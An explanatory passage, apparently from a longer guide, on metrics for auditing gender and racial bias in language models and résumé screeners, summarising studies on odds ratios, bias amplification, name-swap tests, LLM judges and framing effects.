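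A pair of answers that looks fair is equally weak evidence about bias. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of asking ChatGPT for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning depended on the user's name. Suppose it suggests engineering to 60% of men and 40% of women (invented figures). If you compare the answers for one man and one woman, there is a 48% chance that both get the same kind of project, a 36% chance that only the man gets engineering, and a 16% chance that only the woman does. The bias appears only over many pairs, as the difference between 36% and 16%. Corpus-level output metrics are statistics like this, computed over many outputs.

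### How often each group appears

The simplest metrics count people. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, had models write texts about people in 40 occupations and used the pronouns to work out whether each text was about a man or a woman. For each occupation *o*, they calculated the share of texts about men, *p*<sup>m</sup>, and about women, *p*<sup>f</sup>. They then combined the *O* occupations in three ways:

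$$\text{skew}=\frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p_o^{m}-p_o^{f}),\qquad \text{neutrality}=\frac{1}{O}\sum_o |p_o^{m}-p_o^{f}|,\qquad \text{stereotype}=\frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p_o^{s}-p_o^{a})$$

In the stereotype formula, *p*<sup>s</sup> is the share of texts in which the person's gender matches the majority in that occupation, and *p*<sup>a</sup> is the share in which it doesn't.

Suppose a model writes about men in 90% of its texts on engineers and 10% of its texts on nurses. Skew is 0 because the two occupations cancel out, but neutrality and stereotype are both 0.8. (Despite the name, a higher neutrality score means less balance.) If the two percentages were swapped, skew and neutrality would stay the same, but the stereotype score would be −0.8. An auditor who reported only skew would miss the pattern in both cases.

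An even split gets the best score on skew and neutrality. That standard may suit a publisher of children's stories, but it is wrong for a shortlist, which is more naturally compared with the qualified applicants.

### Which words describe each group

Co-occurrence metrics measure which words tend to appear in texts about each group. Suppose an auditor of the invented screener submits 1,000 résumés twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and counts the summaries that contain certain words. (All figures are invented.)

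| Word | Men's summaries | Women's summaries | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| decisive | 60 | 30 | 2.06 |
| supportive | 25 | 50 | 0.49 |
| experienced | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of finding the word in a man's summary by the odds of finding it in a woman's. If *a* of the men's summaries and *b* of the women's contain the word, out of *n* each, then

$$\text{OR}=\frac{a/(n-a)}{b/(n-b)}$$

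For "decisive", the odds ratio is (60/940) / (30/970), or 2.06. A value above 1 means the word is more typical of the men's summaries. For fairly rare words, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the counts, which is 2 here.

The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/60 + 1/940 + 1/30 + 1/970), or 0.23. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 résumés and counts of 6 and 3, the odds ratio would still be 2.06, but the interval would run from 0.5 to 8.5 and the auditor could conclude nothing. (The formula assumes that the summaries are independent, which is only roughly true of matched pairs.)

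In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) applied odds ratios to persuasive messages about energy and climate. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large each wrote 440 messages, one for every combination of two genders, four age groups, five American regions and eleven themes. GPT-4o's most typical nouns for men included "trailblazer" and "patriot", and those for women included "comfort" and "home". Islam adds 1 to each count so that a missing word doesn't cause a division by zero. (The paper's worked example has "driven" making up 25 of 500 adjectives for men and 10 of 600 for women. It gives an odds ratio of 2.47, but the correct figure is 2.93.)

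Islam also measured how forcefully each message tries to persuade. The index adds three parts:

$$\text{PBI}=\frac{H-L}{H+L}+\frac{C-D}{C+D}+0.1\,K$$

*H* and *L* count verbs that suggest high and low agency, *C* counts words of certainty such as "will" and "must", *D* counts hedges such as "might", and *K* counts commands.

| Model | Messages for women | Messages for men | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
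| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The study made twelve such comparisons by gender, for the index and its three parts in each model. A strict correction for twelve tests requires a p-value below about 0.004. Only GPT-4o's difference in the index meets that threshold, though all three models used more certain language for men.

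The prompts told the models whom to persuade, so the results show how models tailor a text on request but don't show that they would do so unasked. The index is also crude. One message gets the maximum score for certainty because it ends with "Shall we?", and the method seems to have counted "trips" in "fishing trips" as a verb.

### Tone, score distributions and decisions

Other metrics use a classifier to score each text for sentiment, regard or toxicity (how likely it is to insult or offend). The sentence "She was delighted to find work as a cleaner" has positive sentiment but gives the woman no particular standing, so sentiment and regard can differ. Gallegos and colleagues give a general condition that covers all of these scores:

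$$|M(G)-M(G')|\le\epsilon$$

*M* is any statistic the evaluator chooses to measure for a group, such as the average sentiment of texts about women or the share of those texts that are toxic. *ε* is the largest difference between groups that the evaluator decides to accept.

Equal averages can hide very different treatment. Suppose four summaries of men each score 0.5 for regard, while four summaries of women score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Both groups average 0.5. The Wasserstein distance detects the difference by comparing the whole distributions. For two groups of equal size, it sorts each group's scores and averages the gaps between scores of the same rank:

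$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_{(i)}-b_{(i)}|$$

Every gap here is 0.4, so the distance is 0.4.

This kind of metric suits matched pairs. Gallegos and colleagues define individual fairness to mean that people who are similar with respect to a task should have similar distributions of outcomes. The two résumés in a matched pair list the same qualifications under different names, so an auditor can run each one many times and measure the distance between the two sets of scores. Two sets of runs with the same name will also differ a little by chance, so the auditor needs the distance between those sets as a baseline.

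For decisions, the simplest metric is the difference between two groups' selection rates. (The impact ratio divides one rate by the other.) If the auditor can see the probability the model gives to each answer, a finer measure is available. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) use one from 70Decisions, a set of yes-or-no questions about matters such as who should get a loan. It averages the difference in log-odds between a group *G* and a reference group *R*:

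$$\text{score}=\operatorname{mean}\left[\ln\frac{p_G}{1-p_G}-\ln\frac{p_R}{1-p_R}\right]$$

Here *p* is the probability of the favourable answer. A score of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 1.35, which raises a 50% chance to 57% or a 10% chance to 13%. The measure picks up small shifts that a count of yes and no answers would miss.

### Exaggerating the training data

A model's outputs can be more lopsided than its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) showed this with systems that label photographs. One system identifies the activity in a picture and who is doing it. The cook was a woman in about 66% of the cooking pictures in its training data, but in 84% of its predictions for cooking pictures.

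The researchers define the bias score of an activity *o* towards a gender *g* as that gender's share of the activity's pictures, where *c* is a count:

$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'}c(o,g')}$$

Amplification is the score in the predictions, *b̃*, minus the score in the training data, *b\**. For women and cooking it is 0.84 − 0.66, or 0.18. The mean amplification adds up these differences for every activity and the gender that it already favoured in training, then divides by the number of activities:

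$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\,b^*(o,g)>1/|G|}\left[\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right]$$

With two genders, 1/|*G*| is one half. The mean amplification over 212 activities was 0.050. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but those with the most uneven gender split tended to change most. For example, men made up 88% of the people "tuning" in the training pictures and 100% in the predictions.

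A system trained for accuracy can amplify bias because choosing the most likely label improves its accuracy when a picture is unclear. If two-thirds of the cooks in its training data are women, "woman" is the best guess for a blurred picture of someone cooking. A system that always made the best guess would label every cook in such pictures a woman.

To correct this, Zhao and colleagues left the trained model alone and adjusted its predictions. They required each activity's gender ratio to stay within a margin *γ* of its training ratio:

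$$b^*-\gamma\;\le\;\frac{\text{men}}{\text{men}+\text{women}}\;\le\;b^*+\gamma$$

They set *γ* to 0.05. This is a corpus-level constraint, because no single picture can satisfy or break it. The best set of labels is the one with the highest total score that meets all the constraints, but searching for it across thousands of pictures at once is impractical. Lagrangian relaxation gets around this by replacing each constraint *j* with a price, *λ*<sub>j</sub>:

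$$L=\sum_i f(y^i)-\sum_j\lambda_j\Big(A_j\sum_i y^i-b_j\Big)$$

Here *f*(*y*<sup>i</sup>) is the model's score for the labels it gives picture *i*, and the expression in brackets is positive when the labels break the constraint. All the Lagrange multipliers start at zero. The algorithm labels each picture separately using the current multipliers, raises the multiplier for every broken constraint, and labels the pictures again. It stops when the labels meet every constraint or after 100 rounds.

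Suppose a model labels the cooks in ten pictures, eight of them as women, and the constraint allows at most 70% (invented figures). If *W* is the number of women and *M* the number of men, the constraint is 0.3*W* − 0.7*M* ≤ 0. With eight women and two men, the left side is 2.4 − 1.4 = 1, which breaks the constraint. The algorithm therefore raises the multiplier *λ* by 0.1 times that amount, from 0 to 0.1. Each "woman" label now lowers the score by 0.3*λ* and each "man" label raises it by 0.7*λ*, so "man" gains *λ* relative to "woman" in every cooking picture. If "woman" leads by 0.25 in the least certain picture, that label switches to "man" when *λ* reaches 0.3, after three increases. Seven of the ten cooks are then labeled as women, which meets the constraint, and the algorithm stops.

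The method changes the model's least confident labels, so it reduces accuracy only slightly. The table gives the results on the test images for activities and for a second system, which labels objects and the gender of the person shown with them.

| | Activities before | Activities after | Objects before | Objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints broken | 149 | 102 | 38 | 16 |
| Mean amplification | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
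| Accuracy measure | 24.14% | 24.01% | 45.40% | 45.38% |

Amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, although many activities still violated their constraints. The method worked less well where the training data were nearly balanced.

The target was the ratio in the training data, so a perfect result would still show women doing two-thirds of the cooking. In the invented screener, a constraint based on past decisions would keep any unfair gap the recruiters had created from growing, but wouldn't reduce it. The employer could choose a different target, but the screener would then have to hold its decisions until it had a large batch, and a borderline applicant's result would depend on who else had applied.

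### Résumé summaries and rankings

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on summarising résumés and ranking them against a job advertisement. They used 525 résumés generated by a language model and 1,175 from a public collection. They added first names typical of Black women, White women, Black men or White men, always with the surname Williams.

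Six models summarised the résumés, five times for each combination of settings. The researchers scored every summary for reading ease, reading time, sentiment, subjectivity and regard. They tested whether the average score on each measure changed with the name, and reported the share of tests that found a significant difference. That share was at or near zero for gender in every model. It was higher for race in most models, and highest in Mixtral 8x7B, at 16.8% on average.

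This metric can't show that 20% of candidates are depicted less favourably, which the paper later describes as a worst case. It counts significance tests, each averaging over many summaries, and a significant difference doesn't necessarily mean a worse description. The reassuring result for gender is also limited, because these five measures could miss the difference between "decisive" and "supportive".

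For the rankings, four embedding models turned résumés and 154 job advertisements into vectors and ranked the résumés by cosine similarity. The researchers changed the name on each résumé in the top *n* and calculated the exclusion rate, the share of these résumés that then fell out of the top *n*. For the top five, this rate averaged 46%.

Most of that exclusion probably comes from unstable rankings, in which very similar résumés compete for a few places, rather than from discrimination. Changing a name to another from the same group had much the same effect as changing it to one from a different group. With Mistral's embedding model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the résumés in the top five. This instability is unfair to individual applicants, but it doesn't by itself put one group at a disadvantage.

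The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias. Mistral's model excluded 63% of the top five when a man's name was changed to a woman's, but 28% when a woman's was changed to a man's. The other three models tended to favour women. Because the favoured group depended on the model, an employer could reverse the bias in its shortlists by changing supplier. White men were the largest group in the top tenth for 73% of advertisements with Mistral's model, while White women were the largest group for 48% with one of Cohere's.

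Changing only the name may also understate the effect of race. When the researchers changed awards, clubs and volunteering along with the name, exclusion rose by a further 16.4 points for résumés changed from White to Black, but only 2.9 points for those changed from Black to White.

### Name tests on chatbots and developers' reports

Eloundou and colleagues ran a much larger test on real requests. They took 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT users, sorted them into 66 tasks, and generated answers to the same prompt for users with different names. GPT-4o then judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. For a prompt *x*, the score is

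$$h(x)=\Pr[\text{stereotype}]-\Pr[\text{reverse stereotype}]$$

and the overall result is the average over all prompts. Subtracting the reverse cases removes differences that arise only because answers vary from run to run.

On random prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in all six models tested. In story writing, it was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. They also found that reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, reduced the bias by a factor of roughly 3 to 12.

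These tests cover "first-person" fairness, meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot. They don't measure how a model treats job applicants whose résumés someone else submits. The researchers said they focused on users partly because OpenAI's 2024 policies prohibited some high-stakes automated decisions about people.

OpenAI still uses the first-person fairness evaluation, which appears in its 2026 system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) It is the only test in the GPT-5.6 card's chapter on bias, which is less than a page long.

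Anthropic tests "bias and integrity" as part of a broader set of safety evaluations. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic says in a single sentence that results on bias and integrity, its usage policy and users' wellbeing were similar to those of earlier models. For the later Mythos 5.1, it describes mixed results on the same broad set, then discusses harmful requests and needless refusals. An employer can't tell from such summaries whether a model would treat two equally qualified applicants alike, so it has to run its own test.

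### When the judge is biased

A metric that uses a classifier or language model as a judge includes the judge's biases. When Eloundou and colleagues told GPT-4o which group had received which answer, it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups. They got better results by hiding which group had received each answer and asking the model to match answers to groups. They then compared its ratings with those of human raters.

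| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

The low rates of racial stereotypes in the study are weaker evidence than the low rates for gender, because GPT-4o may have missed stereotypes that people would notice. The paper's claim that judges from other companies didn't agree substantially better with people holds for gender but not for the Hispanic and White comparison, where Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69, twice GPT-4o's. The samples are small (50 pairs of answers for gender), so an auditor should check several judges against people on the texts being audited.

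Conventional classifiers need a similar check, because pronouns alone can shift their scores, just as they can shift scores on framing axes. Scoring each summary again with the pronouns swapped would reveal any such shift.

### Sample size and repeated tests

The standard error of the difference between two selection rates, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, in groups of *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> people is

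$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

The invented screener advances about 20% of applicants. With 100 women and 100 men, the standard error of the gap between their advancement rates is 5.7 percentage points, so a real 2-point gap would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 of each, the standard error falls to 0.57 points, and a 2-point gap would be clear.

Small samples can also create misleading patterns. Before the main experiment, Islam had each model write 16 messages without regional or thematic details. The odds ratio for professional words, where values above 1 mean more use for men, was 3.58 for Mistral and 0.43 for Llama. The calculation adds 1 to each count, which matters a great deal with so little text. If the men's messages contain 13 trait words and the women's contain 15, a type of word that appears in neither still gets an odds ratio of 1.14.

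Metrics that count significant results depend directly on sample size. Seshadri and colleagues tested whether the four groups appeared equally often among the top résumés. When they combined the advertisements for each occupation, the average share of significant results rose from 3.7% to 30.7%. They attribute the increase more to the metric's sensitivity than to any change in the pattern.

With very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Eloundou and colleagues used up to 100,000 prompts per comparison and noted that differences of less than 1% could pass their test. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Seshadri and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Neither correction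 measures whether a difference is big enough to matter, so an auditor should also report its size and confidence interval.

### The wording of the question

A model can seem fair or biased depending on how the tester words the question. In the ECE example, asking for "some" projects instead of "5" made the difference between names disappear. Lim and colleagues studied this more systematically by asking about the same stereotype or decision in a positive and a negative way, such as whether to approve an applicant or reject one. They call this effect framing, but it is unrelated to framing axes. Their measure, framing disparity, is the bias under positive wording minus the bias under negative wording.

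One of their tests was BBQ, a benchmark that asks about two people when the passage doesn't give enough information to choose between them, so that the right answer is "unknown". Its score is usually

$$(1-\text{accuracy})\times\left(2\,\frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{answers other than "unknown"}}-1\right)$$

A score of zero means no bias, and the table shows scores multiplied by 100. (The DeFrame paper prints the formula with the total number of questions in the denominator. That would give a negative score to a model that answered "unknown" 80% of the time and gave the stereotyped answer the other 20%, wrongly suggesting a bias against the stereotype.) The decision scores are differences in log-odds, with men as the reference group.

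| Test | Model | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, disability | Llama 3.2 3B | −13.3 | 28.1 |
| BBQ, gender | Mistral 7B | 7.4 | 21.5 |
| Decisions, women | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.090 | −0.694 |
| Decisions, non-binary people | Gemma 3 12B | 0.215 | −0.247 |

Gemma favoured non-binary people under one wording and men under the other, but its average score of −0.016 would look almost perfectly fair. Negative wording didn't always make models look worse. In a test of open-ended questions about stereotypes, Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful answers to 8.8% of the positive versions and 3.5% of the negative ones. Lim and colleagues suggest that models are worse at recognising a stereotype in a positive question.

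The paper's correction, also called DeFrame, has the model answer the question, reword it the opposite way, write a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revise its answer. On BBQ, this reduced the bias score by 93% and the framing disparity by 92% on average, but Llama 3.1 8B's disparity for gender fell only from 3.9 to 2.5. The method needs four model calls per question. The main tests used small models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the disparity was generally smaller in the larger ones. Still, anti-bias instructions that worked with simple hiring prompts failed with realistic ones, so an auditor should test the employer's exact prompt and a few rewordings of it.

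### Benchmarks and real tasks

Many benchmarks consist of questions that no ordinary user would ask. Lum and colleagues called these "trick tests" and checked whether they predict bias in more realistic tasks. In the three standard tests, models worked out whom a pronoun referred to or continued phrases such as "accountant is". In the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users for product designers, and exercises for people learning English. Lum and colleagues applied the skew, neutrality and stereotype formulas to both kinds of test.

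Among three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three standard tests, but in only two of the nine combinations of metric and realistic task. Picking a model at random would identify the least biased one in three of the nine combinations on average. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a good result on bedtime stories doesn't show that a model will write fair exercises.

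Nine combinations from three related, old models are limited evidence, and the study covered only gender and occupation. But its results give an employer no reason to think that a benchmark score, or even a realistic test of another task, can replace testing its own screener on résumés.

### Averages that hide subgroups

Gallegos and colleagues point out that a system can treat every group equally on average and still treat people who belong to two groups unfairly. Suppose the invented screener receives equal numbers of applicants from four groups and advances these shares:

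| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| White applicants | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Separate reports on gender and race would show no gap, even though Black men and White women have a third of the chance that White men and Black women have. Real results also vary across subgroups. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes most often for users with White-sounding names and least often for those with Asian-sounding names.

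Subgroups shrink quickly as an auditor splits the data by more attributes. If an auditor splits the employer's 20,000 applicants evenly by two genders, five ethnic groups and ten types of job, each subgroup has 200 people. At a selection rate of 20%, the standard error of the difference between two subgroups is 4 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 8 points could easily be chance. Matched pairs help because the auditor can create as many test résumés as needed for any subgroup, including those with few applicants.

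## Whether the four techniques agree

The screener's word vectors can show a gendered pattern even if its recommendations don't favour men. Researchers call measurements of a model's representations intrinsic and measurements of what a system does in a task extrinsic. The best-known comparison of the two found no reliable correlation between them. Intrinsic and extrinsic measurements are more likely to agree when the decision depends directly on what the intrinsic one captures, as when a program ranks résumés by cosine similarity.

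### Biased embeddings and biased applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, trained hundreds of models to test whether WEAT scores predict bias in applications. The applications were coreference resolution, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, and hate speech detection, in English and Spanish. The embeddings came from word2vec and fastText, a similar method that builds each word's vector partly from fragments of the word.

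The researchers raised and lowered the bias in each embedding to get a range of bias levels. One method changed the training text, removing some stereotypical sentences to reduce bias or some counter-stereotypical ones to increase it. The other changed the finished vectors, for example by moving "she" and "housekeeper" farther apart or closer together. They avoided hard debiasing because it leaves most words with the same neighbours, so they expected it to improve WEAT scores without affecting the applications.

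They then compared each application's recall and precision between groups. Recall is the share of true cases that a system finds, and precision is the share of its positive answers that are right. If a detector has lower recall for abuse of women, it misses more of that abuse.

| Application | Correlation between WEAT and the gap between groups |
|---|---|
| Coreference, English | Moderate and positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
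| Hate speech, English | None overall. For recall, positive when the vectors changed and negative when the text changed |
| Hate speech against women, Spanish | Never positive, and negative for precision with fastText |
| Hate speech against migrants, Spanish | No overall trend, with a few positive and negative results under particular conditions |

The link is clearest in coreference, where the two tests also overlap most because both use common career words. Moving "she" closer to those words directly helps the system connect the pronoun with the job.

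The choice of embedding method could reverse the bias. Before adjustment, the English detector's precision was 10 points higher for abuse of men than for abuse of women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec, although both were trained on English tweets.

These experiments used static vectors, but bias measured in context-dependent vectors doesn't seem to predict bias in applications much better. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) cites two later studies of context-dependent vectors, by Cao and colleagues and by Kaneko and colleagues, that found only weak correlations.

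Two tests of the same language model can also disagree. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run. When they compressed Llama 3.1 8B to three bits per weight, the rate at which it chose stereotyped sentences over counter-stereotyped ones fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, where 50% is neutral. But its bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions rose from 3.8 to 13.0. Another compression method reduced both scores.

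The first improvement may partly reflect a loss of accuracy rather than less bias. The three-bit model's accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 63.1% to 42.6%, and a model closer to guessing will also score closer to 50% on a choice between two sentences.

### Why association and fairness can vary separately

Cabello and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect a close link between association bias and fairness. They call a system fair if it works equally well for users from different groups. Association bias concerns the words that refer to a group, and the group's members may not be the people who use those words most.

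In a thought experiment by Cabello and colleagues, people from four regions use each other's regions as insults. Southerners use "northern", northerners use "eastern", and so on. Suppose each message is a single word. A quarter of each region's messages are the regional insult, and the rest are split equally between another negative word, a positive word and a neutral word. A program sorts the messages by sentiment and treats any word it hasn't learned as neutral. The third row below is the case Cabello and colleagues discuss, and the other rows extend it.

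| What the program has learned | Region names it treats as negative | Accuracy for southerners | Accuracy for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Every word except the four insults | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Every word except "northern" as an insult | 3 | 75% | 100% |
| Every word except a positive slang word that only southerners use | 4 | 75% | 100% |

The first row has association bias and the second has none, but the gap between groups is zero in both. The last row has the same association bias as the first, but a gap of 25 points. In the third row, removing the bias against northerners makes the program worse for southerners and no better for northerners.

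Removing an association helps a group's own members only if they use the associated word more often than other people do, or use it differently. Cabello and colleagues give real examples where other people use the word more often, such as Democrats on Twitter mentioning the Republican Party more than Republicans do.

The argument doesn't transfer directly to hiring, because applicants write their own résumés and are also the people described. But bias in the invented screener's word embeddings could similarly be separate from bias in its decisions. If it decided only on professional certificates, it wouldn't matter whether "engineer" was closer to "he" or "she". It could also mark down applicants who mention softball even if all its job titles were neutral.

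Cabello and colleagues compared 13 language models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. For bias, they used three measures of association between gender and occupations. For fairness, they used two measures of how much better a model predicted the missing words that men chose than those that women chose. They conclude that bias and fairness are uncorrelated.

The data are weaker evidence than the thought experiment, because the paper gives only the sign of each correlation. If you calculate the sizes from its tables and ignore the direction of each bias, five of the six correlations fall between −0.15 and 0.19, but the sixth is 0.61. With only 13 models, chance could easily produce any correlation between −0.55 and 0.55. The results can't rule out a moderate link, and with six comparisons, the 0.61 could also be due to chance. The association measures also gave conflicting results. One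 large version of BERT leaned significantly towards women on one measure and towards men on another.

Probes may be no better at predicting fairness. Cabello and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues, who found no correlation between how easily a classifier can detect an author's group from a model's representations and how equally the model performs across groups.

### When similarity is the decision

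Some hiring software ranks résumés by how close their vectors are to the vector of a job description, so the embedding is part of the decision. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models built on Mistral-7B, using 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They added a first name and the surname Williams to each résumé and selected the 10% with the highest cosine similarity to each description. They tested whether each group made up an equal share of the selected résumés.

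| Groups compared | Tests favouring the first | Tests favouring the second |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men's and Black men's names | 100% | 0% |
| White women's and Black women's names | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| White men's and White women's names | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| Black women's and Black men's names | 66.7% | 14.8% |

These are shares of tests with a significant difference, so the first row doesn't mean that White applicants won 85% of the places. (The paper describes 27 tests, one for each model and occupation, but 8.6% isn't a whole number out of 27. The first row may combine several cut-offs.)

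The result for race reversed when the researchers changed how they chose the names. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. With equally common names, Black names won 51.9% of the tests and White names 22.2%. The disadvantage for Black names in the main test may therefore come partly from their rarity. An applicant named Latisha is disadvantaged either way, but erasing a race direction might not help her if the cause is the rarity of her name. The frequency match is rough, since the counts for "May" and "Hope" presumably include the month and the ordinary noun.

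The choice of embedding model can also change which group benefits, as the later ranking tests by Seshadri and colleagues showed.

A description can become part of a decision in the same way. In *Bias in the Tails*, four models summarised each résumé under eight different names. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that assessed the candidate's fit for the job. The summaries almost never included the name, and they used neutral pronouns. Two of the models also scored the candidate from 1 to 10, using the résumé, the whole summary or only the assessment.

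The table shows how often two names for the same candidate led to different results with a pass mark of 6. The summaries came from Gemma, one of the two judges.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Assessment only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read résumés, average scores differed significantly between groups. When GPT-4o-mini read only the assessments, the group difference disappeared, although more individual results changed when the name changed. The scores differed more when the assessments differed more in how much initiative they credited to the candidate, so the descriptions and decisions agreed for individual candidates even where the group averages did not differ.

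Most of this variation probably came from the model's assessments being unstable from run to run, rather than from a response to race or gender. Of the résumés whose assessments changed by an unusually large amount when the name changed, 72% to 88% also had unusually large changes when the model ran again with the same name.

### Word associations in chatbots

Most people can't see the vectors inside a commercial chatbot, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, turned the association test into a prompt. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or group labels after each. In a test of gender and science, the score is

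$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{science words given to "boy"}}{\text{all science words}}+\frac{\text{humanities words given to "girl"}}{\text{all humanities words}}-1$$

A score of 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a complete one. GPT-4 gave "boy" to five of seven science words and "girl" to five of seven humanities words, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. (The printed formula divides by the number of words each label received, but the paper's own worked example divides by the number in each category, as here.)

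GPT-4 looked nearly unbiased on standard tests, correctly answering that it lacked enough information on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. Yet the association test found stereotypes on 19 of 21 topics across eight models, including GPT-4. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a similar contrast in seven models, which showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender". The pattern may depend on how a model answers, since *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning before answering reduced the bias in some cases.

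Bai and colleagues also asked models to make related decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job.

These experiments provide some of the best evidence that different measures can agree. GPT-4's association scores correlated at 0.36 with WEAT scores from OpenAI's embedding models, and at 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype. An increase in the association score from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%.

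However, Bai and colleagues measured the link between word associations and decisions by putting both tasks in one prompt. GPT-4 made the decision with its own word pairings already in the context, so it may just have stayed consistent with them. The decisions also used much the same words as the association test. The researchers acknowledge that this overlap may make the decisions less realistic, but they consider it an advantage for comparing the two measures.

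The association prompt also makes the model give every word one of two labels, whereas BBQ lets it answer that it can't tell. A model that always picks the likelier label can label every word stereotypically even if its preference is very slight. The score measures how consistently a model leans one way, not how strongly it would favour someone in a decision.

Jessica (2024) replied to an earlier version of the paper in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, arguing that researchers will always be able to construct prompts that reveal unwanted associations. Further training mainly changes a model's answers to prompts like those used in that training, and nobody can cover every prompt. Jessica suggested asking how likely a task is in real use and how the model compares with people doing the same work. By that standard, ranking résumés matters much more than assigning the word "marvelous"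 to a race.

GPT-4 was also less biased when Bai and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, though it was still more likely to give unfavourable roles to people from marginalised groups. Its average scores for these questions, apparently the share of "yes" answers, were 0.85 for marginalised groups and 0.59 for others. The invented screener also considers one applicant at a time, so this result is more relevant to it than the result for choosing between two candidates.

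### Why hiring studies find opposite biases

Wilson and Caliskan mostly found a preference for White and male names, while Gao and colleagues found that most models since 2024 favour Black and female ones. Gao and colleagues tested chatbots, which developers train to avoid offensive and discriminatory answers, and suggest that this training reversed the bias. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which are versions of Mistral-7B with extra training for tasks such as search. Their developers have less reason to correct racial or gender bias.

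But the model's age can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues' panel has only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so the contrast between generations depends heavily on it. Later models also differ widely from one another. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 percentage points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, showed no clear gap.

Measured bias also depends on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that hiring gaps that were small with simple prompts grew when they added realistic details about the company. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in a job from 1 to 10. The wording of the job advertisement affected the racial gap in ratings. When the advertisement used subtly exclusionary language, Black personas had the lowest average ratings, about 6.8 for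 both women and men. Gender made a difference of at most 0.16 within any racial group. These ratings show how models imagine applicants, so they don't directly measure bias in screening.

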